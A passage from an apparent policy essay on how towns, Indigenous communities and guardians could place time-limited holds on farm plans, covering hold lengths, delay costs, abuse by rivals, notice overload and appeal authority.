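| Town downstream | New drains and unusually large nitrogen doses in its catchment | Two weeks |
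| Indigenous community | Lasting changes to places of cultural importance | Two months |
| Guardian for wildlife or future people | Changes that take more than ten years to reverse | Two months |

The length of a hold should depend on how much the delay costs. Suppose 100 hectares of ripe wheat will yield 900 tonnes, and rain during a three-day hold reduces half the crop from bread wheat to animal feed, worth €25 a tonne less. The farmer loses €11,250. If a new drain would add €2,000 a year to profit, a month's delay costs the farmer about €170, or at most €2,000 if the contractor misses the dry season. So nobody outside the farm should be able to hold a harvest except to prevent injury or a breach of the law, but a drain can wait for a survey.

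Rivals could abuse even a short hold. A neighbour who grows the same vegetables could delay a spray for two days while caterpillars eat the farmer's crop. A refundable deposit, waived for people with little money, would discourage this, and anyone who loses several objections could lose the right to immediate holds. The farmer should also be able to end a hold early by changing the plan, for example by using a product that doesn't harm bees.

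Notice can fail when a town receives too many plans to read. If 5,000 farms each send 20 a week, that is 100,000 plans. The town needs a total for the catchment and an alert when a plan exceeds an agreed dose or adds a drain. An agent could write the reasoned answer to an objection, including the data it used and the alternatives it rejected, but the farmer should sign it so that the objector has someone to hold responsible.

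Whoever hears the appeal must be able to order a change on the farm. The Des Moines utility sued public bodies that could repair a drain but had no authority over the nitrogen that entered it. A town that could appeal only to the software vendor would face the same problem if the farmer could switch to another vendor's agent.
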